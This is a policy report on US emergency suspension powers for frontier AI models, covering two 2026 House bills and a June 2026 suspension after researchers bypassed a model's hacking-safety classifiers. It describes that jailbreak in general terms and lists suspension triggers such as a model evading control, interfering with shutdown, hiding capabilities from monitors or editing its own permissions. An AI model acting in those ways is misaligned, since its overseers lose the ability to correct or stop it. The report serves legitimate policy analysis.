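# Emergency suspension of frontier AI models pending review: timing, lapse and standards of evidence

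## What an emergency suspension is and what a law on it must settle

An emergency suspension is a binding government order to stop offering, using or developing an AI model. An official issues it before anyone has fully examined the case. This report covers orders against frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. If a government fears that such a model is about to help someone attack a power grid, it can't wait for a year-long inquiry, so it suspends the model first and holds the inquiry afterwards. The United States first suspended models this way in June 2026, when it acted against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, both built by Anthropic.

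In July 2026 members of the U.S. House of Representatives introduced two bills that would write such a power into statute. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would give the power to the Secretary of Commerce. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would give it to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Neither had passed by late November, when Lieu's bill was still in committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. The changes it lists concern state law, incident reporting and audits, so the July text is still the best guide to how the bill's emergency power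 would work.

### What an order can switch off

The effect of a suspension depends largely on where the model runs. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Most frontier developers keep that file to themselves and run the model on servers they own or rent. Users send requests through an app or a programming interface and receive only the answers. Running a trained model is called inference. If the developer, a single company with a known address, stops inference, every user loses the model at the same moment, whatever they have on their own machines.

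Other developers publish the weights, so anyone can download the file, copy it and run it on their own hardware. An order to such a developer can take the file off its website and halt work on a successor. It can't recall copies already downloaded, which keep working without any connection to the developer. An order under the FRONTIER Act would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone else who knows of the order and acts in concert with them. It would not bind a stranger who downloaded the file last month and runs it alone. The order would also cover modified versions of the model (such as a fine-tuned or compressed copy) and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, but presumably only when held by people the order already binds. The AI Kill Switch Act applies to companies that offer a model to others through a hosted service or something similar and that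 earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. An order on open weights is therefore most useful before publication. The FRONTIER Act would allow an order that early, because its definition of deployment includes making a model available for copying.

Where the developer controls access to the model, a suspension order can restrict all or part of its use. It can end public access, cut off some users (a single account, a category of customers, or everyone whose requests fit a suspicious pattern), or disable one capability, so that the model still drafts letters but no longer runs code on outside computers. These restrictions all leave the developer's own staff free to use the model, which is also dangerous if the model is evading the developer's control. An order can therefore cover internal use as well. It can also stop further training, although a badly drafted ban would prevent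 the developer from using training to correct the fault.

The FRONTIER Act would allow every one of these. The Secretary could also make an order depend on safeguards, for instance by permitting access only while a particular filter is running. The AI Kill Switch Act lists stopping inference, ending user access, suspending an account or use pattern, and shutting the system down, but nothing on training. It also directs the Secretary to consider gentler steps when writing rules on what companies must be technically able to do. These include slowing the model or moving the operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. That last option matters if a hospital or a utility has built the model into its work.

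### Withdrawal, fines and licensing

A suspension, unlike a permanent withdrawal, is supposed to leave the product intact. The AI Kill Switch Act requires a company that receives an order to preserve the weights and operating records, which keeps both the product and the evidence in existence. But the longer a suspension lasts, the more it can resemble a withdrawal. A final order under the FRONTIER Act lasts 90 days, but the Secretary may renew it any number of times, and a model that has been off the market for a year may have few customers left.

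A fine punishes a breach, and the model can keep running while the company pays. A suspension is based on danger, not fault, so a developer that has followed every rule can still receive one. In both bills the heaviest fines are for disobeying an order, up to $10 million per violation per day under the FRONTIER Act and up to $20 million per day under the AI Kill Switch Act. Wilfully violating a FRONTIER Act order could also bring up to ten years in prison.

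If the government does nothing, a model stays off the market under a licensing law, which requires approval before release, but stays on it under a suspension power. The United States formally has no mandatory licensing of frontier models. The administration's executive order of June 2026 disclaims any such scheme, and writers at Just Security, a legal-analysis site, argue that the President could not have created one without authority from a statute. But the think tank Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, calls the framework that followed the order voluntary in name only. The administration had still not published that framework in mid-October, as Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

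### The two-stage form

A two-stage law lets the government issue a suspension order quickly on limited evidence, but then requires it to justify the order with stronger evidence or let the order lapse. The FRONTIER Act has the most complete version of this approach.

It begins with a trigger, the fact or risk that must exist before anyone may use the power. The FRONTIER Act's trigger is an "imminent catastrophic risk". That means a present or impending risk, both foreseeable and material, that the model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

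- the model gives help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available;
- it carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, the Secretary may act only after an incident. Qualifying incidents include a model interfering with a lawful shutdown, hiding a capability from a monitoring system, or causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage through conduct its developer or operator did not intend. Events during structured testing don't count.

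That exclusion matters for jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a technique for getting a model past its safeguards (the training, filters and monitoring that keep it from giving dangerous help), perhaps by presenting a forbidden request as a harmless exercise. A model that refused to help with a nerve agent yesterday may help today because somebody has found the right wording, even though its weights haven't changed. If testers find the jailbreak before any criminal does, the Secretary of Commerce could treat it as evidence of an impending risk, but the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to wait for an incident. Warnings could also come from independent verification organisations, the licensed outside bodies that would assess the largest developers' models and risk controls. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that such a body would have 72 hours to refer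 an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce.

The Secretary can then issue a provisional order, a short-term order based on a preliminary view of the evidence. No technical assessment is needed at this point. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary determines in writing that the danger is too close to wait. The order takes effect when the developer receives it, and it must state the reasons, a timeline for compliance and the conditions for lifting it. The provisions for checking compliance are weak, because the section on emergency orders includes penalties but no inspection step. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the company must confirm that it has carried out the order, and the Secretary must verify this through an audit, a site visit or similar means.

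The full review comes next, and both sides can present evidence. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has thirty days from the request to hold it and decide. A final order requires a full written finding and can be issued only after the hearing ends or the ten days pass without a request. The calendar below shows the timing if the developer makes the request on the last possible day.

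| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer receives the provisional order, which takes effect |
| 10 | The developer asks for a hearing |
| 40 | The Secretary's time to decide runs out |
| 45 | The provisional order ends, unless a final order has already replaced it |
| 134 | A final order issued on day 44 ends, unless the Secretary renews it |

The Secretary may lift an order, and must do so once the stated conditions are met or the imminent risk has gone. A developer that applies to have an order lifted gets an answer within 14 days. An order may also lapse, meaning it ends automatically when a fixed period passes without the required review or renewal. Renewal extends an order beyond its period. Some laws might allow renewal on request, but under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary would need to make a new finding based on the facts at that time.

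Trahan's summary of this bill gives the provisional order 45 days, but under the bill's text it can end sooner, seven days after the Secretary's decision on the hearing. The Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional one is in effect, and can issue a second provisional order against the same activity only if the facts are materially different. A Secretary who is one day late therefore loses the order and can't reissue it on the same facts.

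No court may halt the provisional order before a final order is issued, except on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. A federal district court in Washington can then set the final order aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

The AI Kill Switch Act has no second stage of this kind. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary has five days to answer. If the Secretary doesn't answer, the request counts as refused. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The bill sets no end date for an order, so an order stays in force if officials do nothing, whereas under the other bill it would lapse.

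### Burden and standard of proof

Any review needs a rule for doubtful cases. The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence doesn't settle the matter. The standard of proof is how sure the decision-maker must be that the trigger is met. American lawyers usually describe standards as rungs on a ladder, and three of them come up most often in arguments about emergency powers:

- Reasonable suspicion: specific facts point to the danger, so that it is more than a hunch, though it may well turn out to be false.
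- Preponderance of the evidence: the claim is more likely true than not.
- Clear and convincing evidence: the claim is highly probable, though the proof may fall short of what a criminal conviction needs.

At a FRONTIER Act hearing, the Secretary would bear the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't define that phrase, which isn't the name of any of these standards.

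The standard of proof and the trigger for a suspension involve different probabilities. An official might be 90% sure that a model creates a 3% chance of disaster. The standard of proof determines whether 90% is sure enough, while the trigger determines whether a 3% chance is bad enough to act on. A legislature could set a demanding standard of proof and still let officials act on a small chance of disaster.

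### One case, three connected questions

Decisions about how long an order lasts, how much proof it needs and who can see the evidence depend on one another. A hypothetical case shows why.

A company hosts a popular model. On Monday a researcher sends the responsible agency a jailbreak that she believes gets the model to write attack code for the controllers in water plants. Agency staff try it ten times that evening and get something plausible three times. An outside laboratory needs three weeks to find out whether the code would work in a real plant. Finding out whether anyone has already used the jailbreak means searching the company's usage logs, which takes ten days.

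On Monday night, then, the agency has a reasonable suspicion and nothing better. If the law allows a 14-day order, acting on that suspicion is fairly easy to defend, since a false alarm costs the customers two weeks. Take away the end date and the same three results out of ten could keep the model off for a year. The company would have a good case that a year's closure needs stronger proof. (The cheaper a mistaken order is compared with a missed disaster, the less certainty it takes to justify one.)

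But a 14-day order ends with only half of the evidence in, because the logs arrive on day 10 and the laboratory reports on day 21. Suppose the review takes place on day 14 and the standard is more likely than not. Whichever side bears the burden of proof loses, because without the laboratory reports the agency can't show that the code works and the company can't show that it is harmless. If the agency loses, the model goes back online a week before anyone knows whether the code works. Thirty days would be enough for both the logs and the reports to arrive, but a false alarm would then leave customers without the model for about twice as long, and three results out of ten start to look like a weak reason for that.

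The company also controls the logs. If the order lapses on day 14 regardless, a company that would rather keep them private has a reason to search slowly. A legislature can address this by tolling, which means stopping the legal clock for a stated reason, in this case until the logs arrive. The agency may also have secret evidence, such as an intercepted message suggesting that a criminal group already has the jailbreak. A company that never learns of the message will spend its two weeks preparing an answer to the wrong accusation. For a hearing under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to give the developer all the information behind the order, and the section makes no exception for classified material.

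## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

Anthropic says it received no comparable disclosure when the Commerce Department acted against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Neither bill existed yet, so the department used export-control law, which restricts foreign access to sensitive goods and technology. Customers lost access to both models on the evening of June 12 and regained access to Fable 5 on July 1. The department never published its order, so much of what the public knows comes either from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in defending its models, or from officials who spoke anonymously.

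### A voluntary review and a launch

President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models on June 2, a week before the launch. The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). The main change was a shorter review. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that the draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before other trusted partners received it, while the signed order gives up to 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days.

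The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs several agencies to design the review within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) is to decide which models the review covers, using classified tests of their hacking ability, and developers may choose to hand those models over early. The order creates no power to stop a release, but a closing provision preserves agencies' existing powers, which included export control.

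Anthropic released both models on June 9, long before the 60 days were up. Several sources nonetheless told Fox Business that officials had made clear to the company that this launch would be the order's first test case (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for people who defend computer systems. Fable 5 went to the general public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block the model from answering when a request or a reply looks like harmful hacking. The government was alarmed that an ordinary subscriber who got past the classifiers might have something close to Mythos 5.

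Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities at once. *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, The Irish Times' version of a Financial Times report, cites people close to the matter who said that agencies within the Commerce Department had also tested Fable 5 and approved it days before the launch. The department's testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had an agreement with Anthropic to test models before release. However, the claim of approval rests on unnamed people, and "approved" is an odd description of the result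 because the testing was voluntary.

Then researchers at Amazon found a way round the classifiers. Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Amazon took this to Anthropic first. *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with the White House on Thursday, June 11, after the White House had asked for feedback. The Financial Times puts his talks with officials on the Friday and describes his worry as being about frontier models generally. Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

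### The day of the order

By Friday morning the matter had reached senior White House staff. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and others met to discuss it, then tried to reach Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A person close to the company told Cai and Haslett that the first request for him came around noon and that he was on the phone within 75 minutes. Over three calls he argued that the bypass was specific and far less dangerous than a jailbreak that would remove the safeguards altogether. Bessent and Cairncross didn't accept this. A White House official said that they had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof".

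They urged Amodei to withdraw the model voluntarily and work with the government on the flaw. He asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing it, according to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a fuller copy of the same Politico report. According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, later wrote that Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything and had received no details to work from. Perhaps both sides are describing a company that was willing to investigate but wanted to keep the model running while it did.

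The officials saw a risk in waiting. Fable 5 had been public for three days, Anthropic had assured them that its guardrails would hold, and a company that both sides trusted had just bypassed those guardrails. The June 2 order gave the officials no way to stop a release. "Export controls were a last resort," a senior White House official told Politico, "after begging them for hours to work with us" (quoted by IAPP, the privacy professionals' association). Sacks also described the step as reluctant and said the administration wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak.

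The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time. News reports often say the company had 90 minutes to comply, but accounts of that deadline differ. The Irish Times cites a person close to Anthropic who says the company had 90 minutes to comply and got no detailed concerns before the order. Fox Business cites a source close to the company who says officials asked it during their first call to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. In that version, the deadline came before any order. Both accounts come from Anthropic's side, and under either one, 90 minutes is too short to test a disputed bypass.

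Lutnick wrote that "until further notice" Anthropic would need an individual licence to export or transfer either model to any destination, or to any foreign person anywhere. Bloomberg, which saw a copy of the letter, reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Reuters, which also saw a copy, reported that he cited a risk of military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern obtaining the models (Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Both reports can be right if Lutnick named a danger but left out the facts behind it. Anthropic also says the letter gave no specific details of the concern.

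The reported text of the order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans. But under American export law, sharing controlled technology with a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's own country (a "deemed export"). The ban therefore applied to foreign nationals everywhere, including in Anthropic's own offices. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, and Lutnick had threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. The company has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on citizenship and nationality, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). If it does collect that data, a second order with the same wording might cut off far fewer people.

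### What export-control law provides

Outside lawyers had to infer the directive's legal basis. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* on the legal site Lawfare, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) both concluded that it was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses that Act to control civilian technology that also has military uses. The Act allows BIS to "inform" a single company privately that a particular export now needs a licence. BIS had sent such "is informed" letters before, mostly to stop sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security called this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national.

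It is less clear which part of the law Lutnick relied on. Just Security described the power over activities that may help develop weapons of mass destruction. Four House members understood the letter to rest on a rule about military-intelligence users and on the Act's provisions on emerging technologies, and they asked Lutnick on June 18 to confirm this (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Their reading fits what Reuters saw in the letter. Two of the four, Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, introduced rival suspension bills in July.

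As a way of suspending a model, this law gives the developer very little procedure:

- **Notice.** The licence requirement takes effect as soon as the letter arrives. BIS doesn't have to consult the public first, and its head, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that no interagency review took place and that none was required, as S&P Global (2026) reported. The four House members had pointed to a provision on emerging technologies that does call for interagency and public notice, and had asked whether the department had followed it.
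- **Reasons.** The government doesn't publish these letters, and on Anthropic's account even the recipient got no specifics.
- **Hearing and court review.** The 2018 Act exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on agency hearings and court review. A challenger is left mostly with arguments that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution.
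- **End date.** There was none. Anthropic could apply for a licence, but the requirement would last until the department withdrew it.

Officials also gave different accounts of what would end the suspension. In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), one official said on June 12 that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. Another told the Financial Times that patching the jailbreak could resolve the matter. Anthropic could write a patch but could do little to secure the government's systems. The House members asked what criteria would govern a withdrawal and who would decide.

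Export law may also not cover this situation at all. Fable 5 is a hosted model, so its weights never reach the user. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreign access to hosted software, and Rozenshtein notes that the House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January to extend them to such access. A control on the weights alone would have a stronger legal basis, but it would not affect ordinary users, and it would restrict Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to fix the flaw. The government could argue instead that it was controlling dangerous outputs, such as attack code, as a kind of technology. A ban on all foreign use would then make sense only if the filters don't work, which the two sides disputed.

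No court had settled any of this by the time the order ended. Anthropic negotiated rather than sue, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, filed suit in federal court in Washington on June 23. Legion is an American company whose developers include Canadians working from Canada. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that it argued, among other grounds, that the directive exceeded the government's powers under the 2018 Act. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that it asked the judge to vacate the order. Fable 5 was back eight days after the filing, so Legion had little left to gain from an injunction.

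### The dispute over the bypass

Anthropic's main defence was that Fable 5 had done nothing other models couldn't do. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reports that its older Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report when given the same tasks. It also reports that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one exploit demonstration. If that's right, suspending Fable 5 denied attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, and a Chinese intelligence service could have used Kimi K2.7.

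This result comes only from Anthropic, but it's plausible because Amazon could easily contradict it if it were false. It shows that weaker models can match what Fable 5 did on the flaws in Amazon's report, which Anthropic had described as relatively simple, but not what the same technique would have produced on harder targets, where Fable 5 should be better than Haiku. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos. But administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened up the model's full hacking abilities, and Sacks wrote of the "operability of a cyber weapon".

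Outsiders can't tell who was right. Amazon declined to discuss what it had told officials, and the NSA's check became public only through an anonymous official's remark. Anthropic says the government had given it only verbal evidence as of June 12. Anthropic was partly guessing at the case against it, based on a report it had found and reviewed and believed was the basis for the order.

The order may have had a second reason. According to the White House's account in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the administration had threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that an organisation abroad with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said that such suspicions were part of the reason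 for the June order. That would explain why Lutnick wrote about foreign military intelligence. It would also mean that much of the public argument was about the wrong thing, because Anthropic's statement of June 12 deals only with the jailbreak, and a better classifier on Fable 5 would not change who has a Mythos account.

Security experts mostly took Anthropic's side in public. In an open letter on June 14, cybersecurity executives and specialists asked the administration to lift the restrictions. Reuters counted more than 80 signatories and Bloomberg more than a hundred, from companies including Nvidia, Adobe and Google. They wrote that the action had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Their expertise is better evidence of how useful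 the models are to defenders than of what the bypass could do, since the published accounts don't indicate that they had seen Amazon's findings or the NSA's view of them. Google also had an interest as a Glasswing partner.

Many observers also asked why the government had singled out Anthropic. The order did not cover OpenAI's models, although the Financial Times reported that they had shown comparable abilities. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the two were in litigation. The administration said the matters were unrelated, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth undercut that claim by publicly treating the June order as proof that he had been right to throw the company out of the Pentagon. But Amazon's warning was real, and later in June the government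 also asked OpenAI to limit the rollout of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, which suggests that it was worried about the most capable models more broadly.

CAISI could presumably clear up much of this. People close to the matter say that agencies in its department approved Fable 5 before launch. When House members pressed Kessler on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he replied that assessment was CAISI's responsibility and said of the order, "It wasn't based on a phone call." Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. It's hard to see how all three accounts could be the whole truth. If CAISI thought the old safeguards were that strong, its assessment seems a poor basis for the order, unless the order was really about China. None of the three accounts comes from CAISI.

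### Negotiating the models back

The review that followed was a negotiation between the company and the officials who had issued the order, and no independent party heard both sides. Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on June 15, and talks continued roughly daily. Commerce teams led the technical discussions while Bessent worked with the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, to re-engage the company, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

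Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier to target the behaviour in Amazon's report. It says the classifier blocks "the specific technique" in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too limited to help an attacker. The figure is Anthropic's own and covers only one technique, and the company does not state how many attempts or variations it is based on. Security experts had told the Financial Times that a fix would take weeks and that new bypasses might still appear afterwards. Anthropic concedes the second point, saying that it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

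Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. In a letter of June 26, he said the department had evaluated the "diversion risks", or the risk of the models reaching the wrong hands, and that suitable safeguards were in place. Anthropic could now supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and its own foreign staff could use the model again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 remained suspended, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes sense if the worry is about who the users are.

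On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models. Reuters saw this letter too, and Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists three things that Anthropic had agreed to do:

- look for security risks on its own initiative and deal with them;
- cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- report malicious activity to the government.

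Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company failed to keep its commitments. Anthropic separately promised to give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, to quickly share what it learns about jailbreaks, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it wasn't clear which changes had persuaded officials to withdraw the controls, and the department didn't answer when asked.

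Some government control remained after the licence requirement for Mythos 5 ended. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on expanding access to its other partners at home and abroad. In July Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they didn't follow the path in the June 2 order. A developer that heard this might reasonably doubt how voluntary the review was.

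### What the shutdown cost

Legion, which claimed the most dramatic loss, told the court that the harm was "immediate, irreparable and existential" and that it could never regain the lost ground in such a fast-moving business, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). This claim comes from a plaintiff's complaint and concerns a model that had been on sale for three days.

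The suspension may have harmed cyber defenders more. Earlier in June Anthropic had extended Mythos to more than 150 organisations, and many were using it to find flaws in their own systems before attackers did. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, told Bloomberg Government that time for this work was already running out and that the restriction left even less. Allied governments also lost access. Many of them already relied on Mythos for defence, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Helen Toner, who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought export control "very poorly suited" to the purpose for this reason. None of these accounts identifies a breach that Mythos would have prevented or quantifies the work that defenders lost.

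The fix was still causing problems for users after July 1. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless requests in routine coding and debugging, and those requests go to the less capable Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, whose publisher discloses a tie to Amazon's board, reports that some users also found that Fable 5 now refused basic biology questions. Anthropic said it would refine the classifiers over the following weeks.

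### Deadlines and proof in hindsight

The order set no deadline and lasted 18 days. Anthropic wanted its product back on the market and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The government also had reason to hurry, because a long ban on a leading model could have shaken confidence in American AI. A deadline matters most when one side is content to wait, and neither side was. The 45-day limit in the FRONTIER Act would not have expired until July 27, after the order had ended. A 14-day limit would have expired on June 26, when Lutnick was still keeping Fable 5 off the market, and he would have had to justify continuing the suspension or let the model return.

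The new bills would also have changed the argument over proof. No one has reported an attack that used the bypass, and the AI Kill Switch Act doesn't count events during structured testing, so the Secretary of Homeland Security would probably have had no power to act. Under the FRONTIER Act, help with a cyber weapon counts only if that help isn't publicly available, so Anthropic's tests on weaker models would have been central to the case. If the company had asked for a hearing, the Secretary of Commerce would have had to answer those tests there, which nobody had to do in June, at least in public.

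The quiet ending doesn't show whether the original decision was right. The public record would look the same whether Amazon's technique opened up the whole of Mythos, in which case the suspension may have prevented a serious attack, or the bypass was trivial and the government overreacted. Anthropic obeyed within hours, controlled every copy that its customers used and had staff in Washington by the Monday. An order against a developer that fought in court, or whose weights were already on the internet, could have gone very differently.

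## The view that an order should stand until the government lifts it

Lutnick's June order had no end date and lasted until he withdrew it. On one view, every emergency suspension should work that way, with a dangerous model staying offline until officials decide it can safely return. The AI Kill Switch Act would put something close to this into law, although its sponsors have said little about how long an order should last.

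### The case for leaving the end open

Supporters of this view argue that restoring a dangerous model by mistake could do permanent harm, for example if somebody used it to release a pathogen that killed people. Suspending a harmless model costs the developer revenue and deprives its customers of a tool, but most of that loss stops when the model returns.

Suppose officials see a 5% chance that a restored model would help cause an attack in the coming month that does $10 billion in damage. The expected loss is $500 million. If another month of suspension would cost the developer and its customers $200 million, keeping the model off is cheaper, even after a missed deadline, because the delay changes neither figure.

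The danger from a model doesn't subside with time as a flood does, because the model's abilities stay in its weights. Someone with a working jailbreak can save it until the order ends, and if the end date is public, they will know how long to wait.

A developer could also stall until the order expires, like the company in the water-plant example that searches its logs slowly. Without a fixed end date, delay costs the developer money, so it has a reason to cooperate. Tolling, which pauses the deadline while the developer stalls, would remove much of the benefit of stalling, but it wouldn't help a government office that falls behind.

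The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) identifies a weakness in a proposed framework that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release. Developers could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement would depend on CAISI having enough staff. Emergency suspensions that lapsed at a deadline would have the same weakness, since a dangerous model could return because its reviewers were busy with another one.

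### What the sponsors and backers say

The bill's sponsors and backers argue more generally, in the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), that companies must be able to shut their systems down and that the government needs clear authority to order them to. Lieu's office calls the use of export law in June awkward. The legal think tank LawAI also wanted legislation, partly because the ad hoc response had given the affected company no due process.

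Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares shutdown controls to the brakes that let a car go fast. Connor Leahy of ControlAI says the government must be able to shut down AIs that threaten national security. The press release also cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability.

None of this concerns how long an order should last. Everyone quoted could consistently support an order that lapsed after 60 days, and the poll result concerns whether an off switch should exist. The lack of an end date comes from the bill's text and could be deliberate or an omission.

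The backers also describe the trigger differently from one another. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation says the government could act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI says it could act when a serious incident occurs. Steinhauser's version matches the emergency clause. The words "credible risk" appear in the bill, but in a passage on what technical controls the Secretary should consider requiring.

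### How the emergency clause works

Under the bill, H.R. 9917 in the U.S. House of Representatives, the Secretary of Homeland Security would act through the director of CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency, and would first have to determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill sets no standard of proof for this determination, so a court would have to decide whether reasonable suspicion was enough. The Secretary would also have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither would have a veto.

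The bill's triggers include concealment, interference with a shutdown, large-scale harm and any "loss-of-control scenario". In such a scenario, a model pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend, for instance by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights. No one has to be hurt, so a coding agent that edits its own permissions to finish a job might qualify. An order has to wait until one of these incidents has happened, but the incident can be minor.

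The order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". A minor incident should presumably lead to a minor restriction, but the Secretary doesn't have to try a milder measure before ordering a full shutdown. The company must carry out the order and, as far as practicable, tell its users. The Secretary must report to Congress on the determination, the actions ordered and the company involved. The bill sets no deadline for this report and doesn't require it to include when the order is likely to end.

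The company's 48-hour petition for reconsideration doesn't pause the order, and the Secretary's silence after five days counts as refusal. A rule like that can protect the applicant, because it stops an agency from blocking a lawsuit by never replying. But the company doesn't seem to need that protection here, since the bill lets it go to court without petitioning first. In practice, the rule lets the Secretary turn down a petition without giving reasons or even reading it.

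Any court challenge within the 60-day limit would go to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The bill doesn't specify how closely the judges should examine the Secretary's decision or how soon they must rule. Presumably they would apply the general rule against arbitrary agency action. The bill doesn't prevent them from pausing the order while they consider the case, whereas the FRONTIER Act would prevent this at the provisional stage.

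The bill provides no further steps after day 60. It sets no end date for the order, requires no scheduled review, and creates no duty to lift the order once the danger has gone. It also has no procedure for a company that has fixed the fault. A developer that needs three months to retrain its model would finish after both deadlines had passed. It could still ask the Secretary to lift the order, and might be able to sue over a refusal under general administrative law, but the bill provides for neither.

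### A bypass and an escape

Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problems behind both the June suspension and the Hugging Face incident in July. The emergency power probably would not have covered either.

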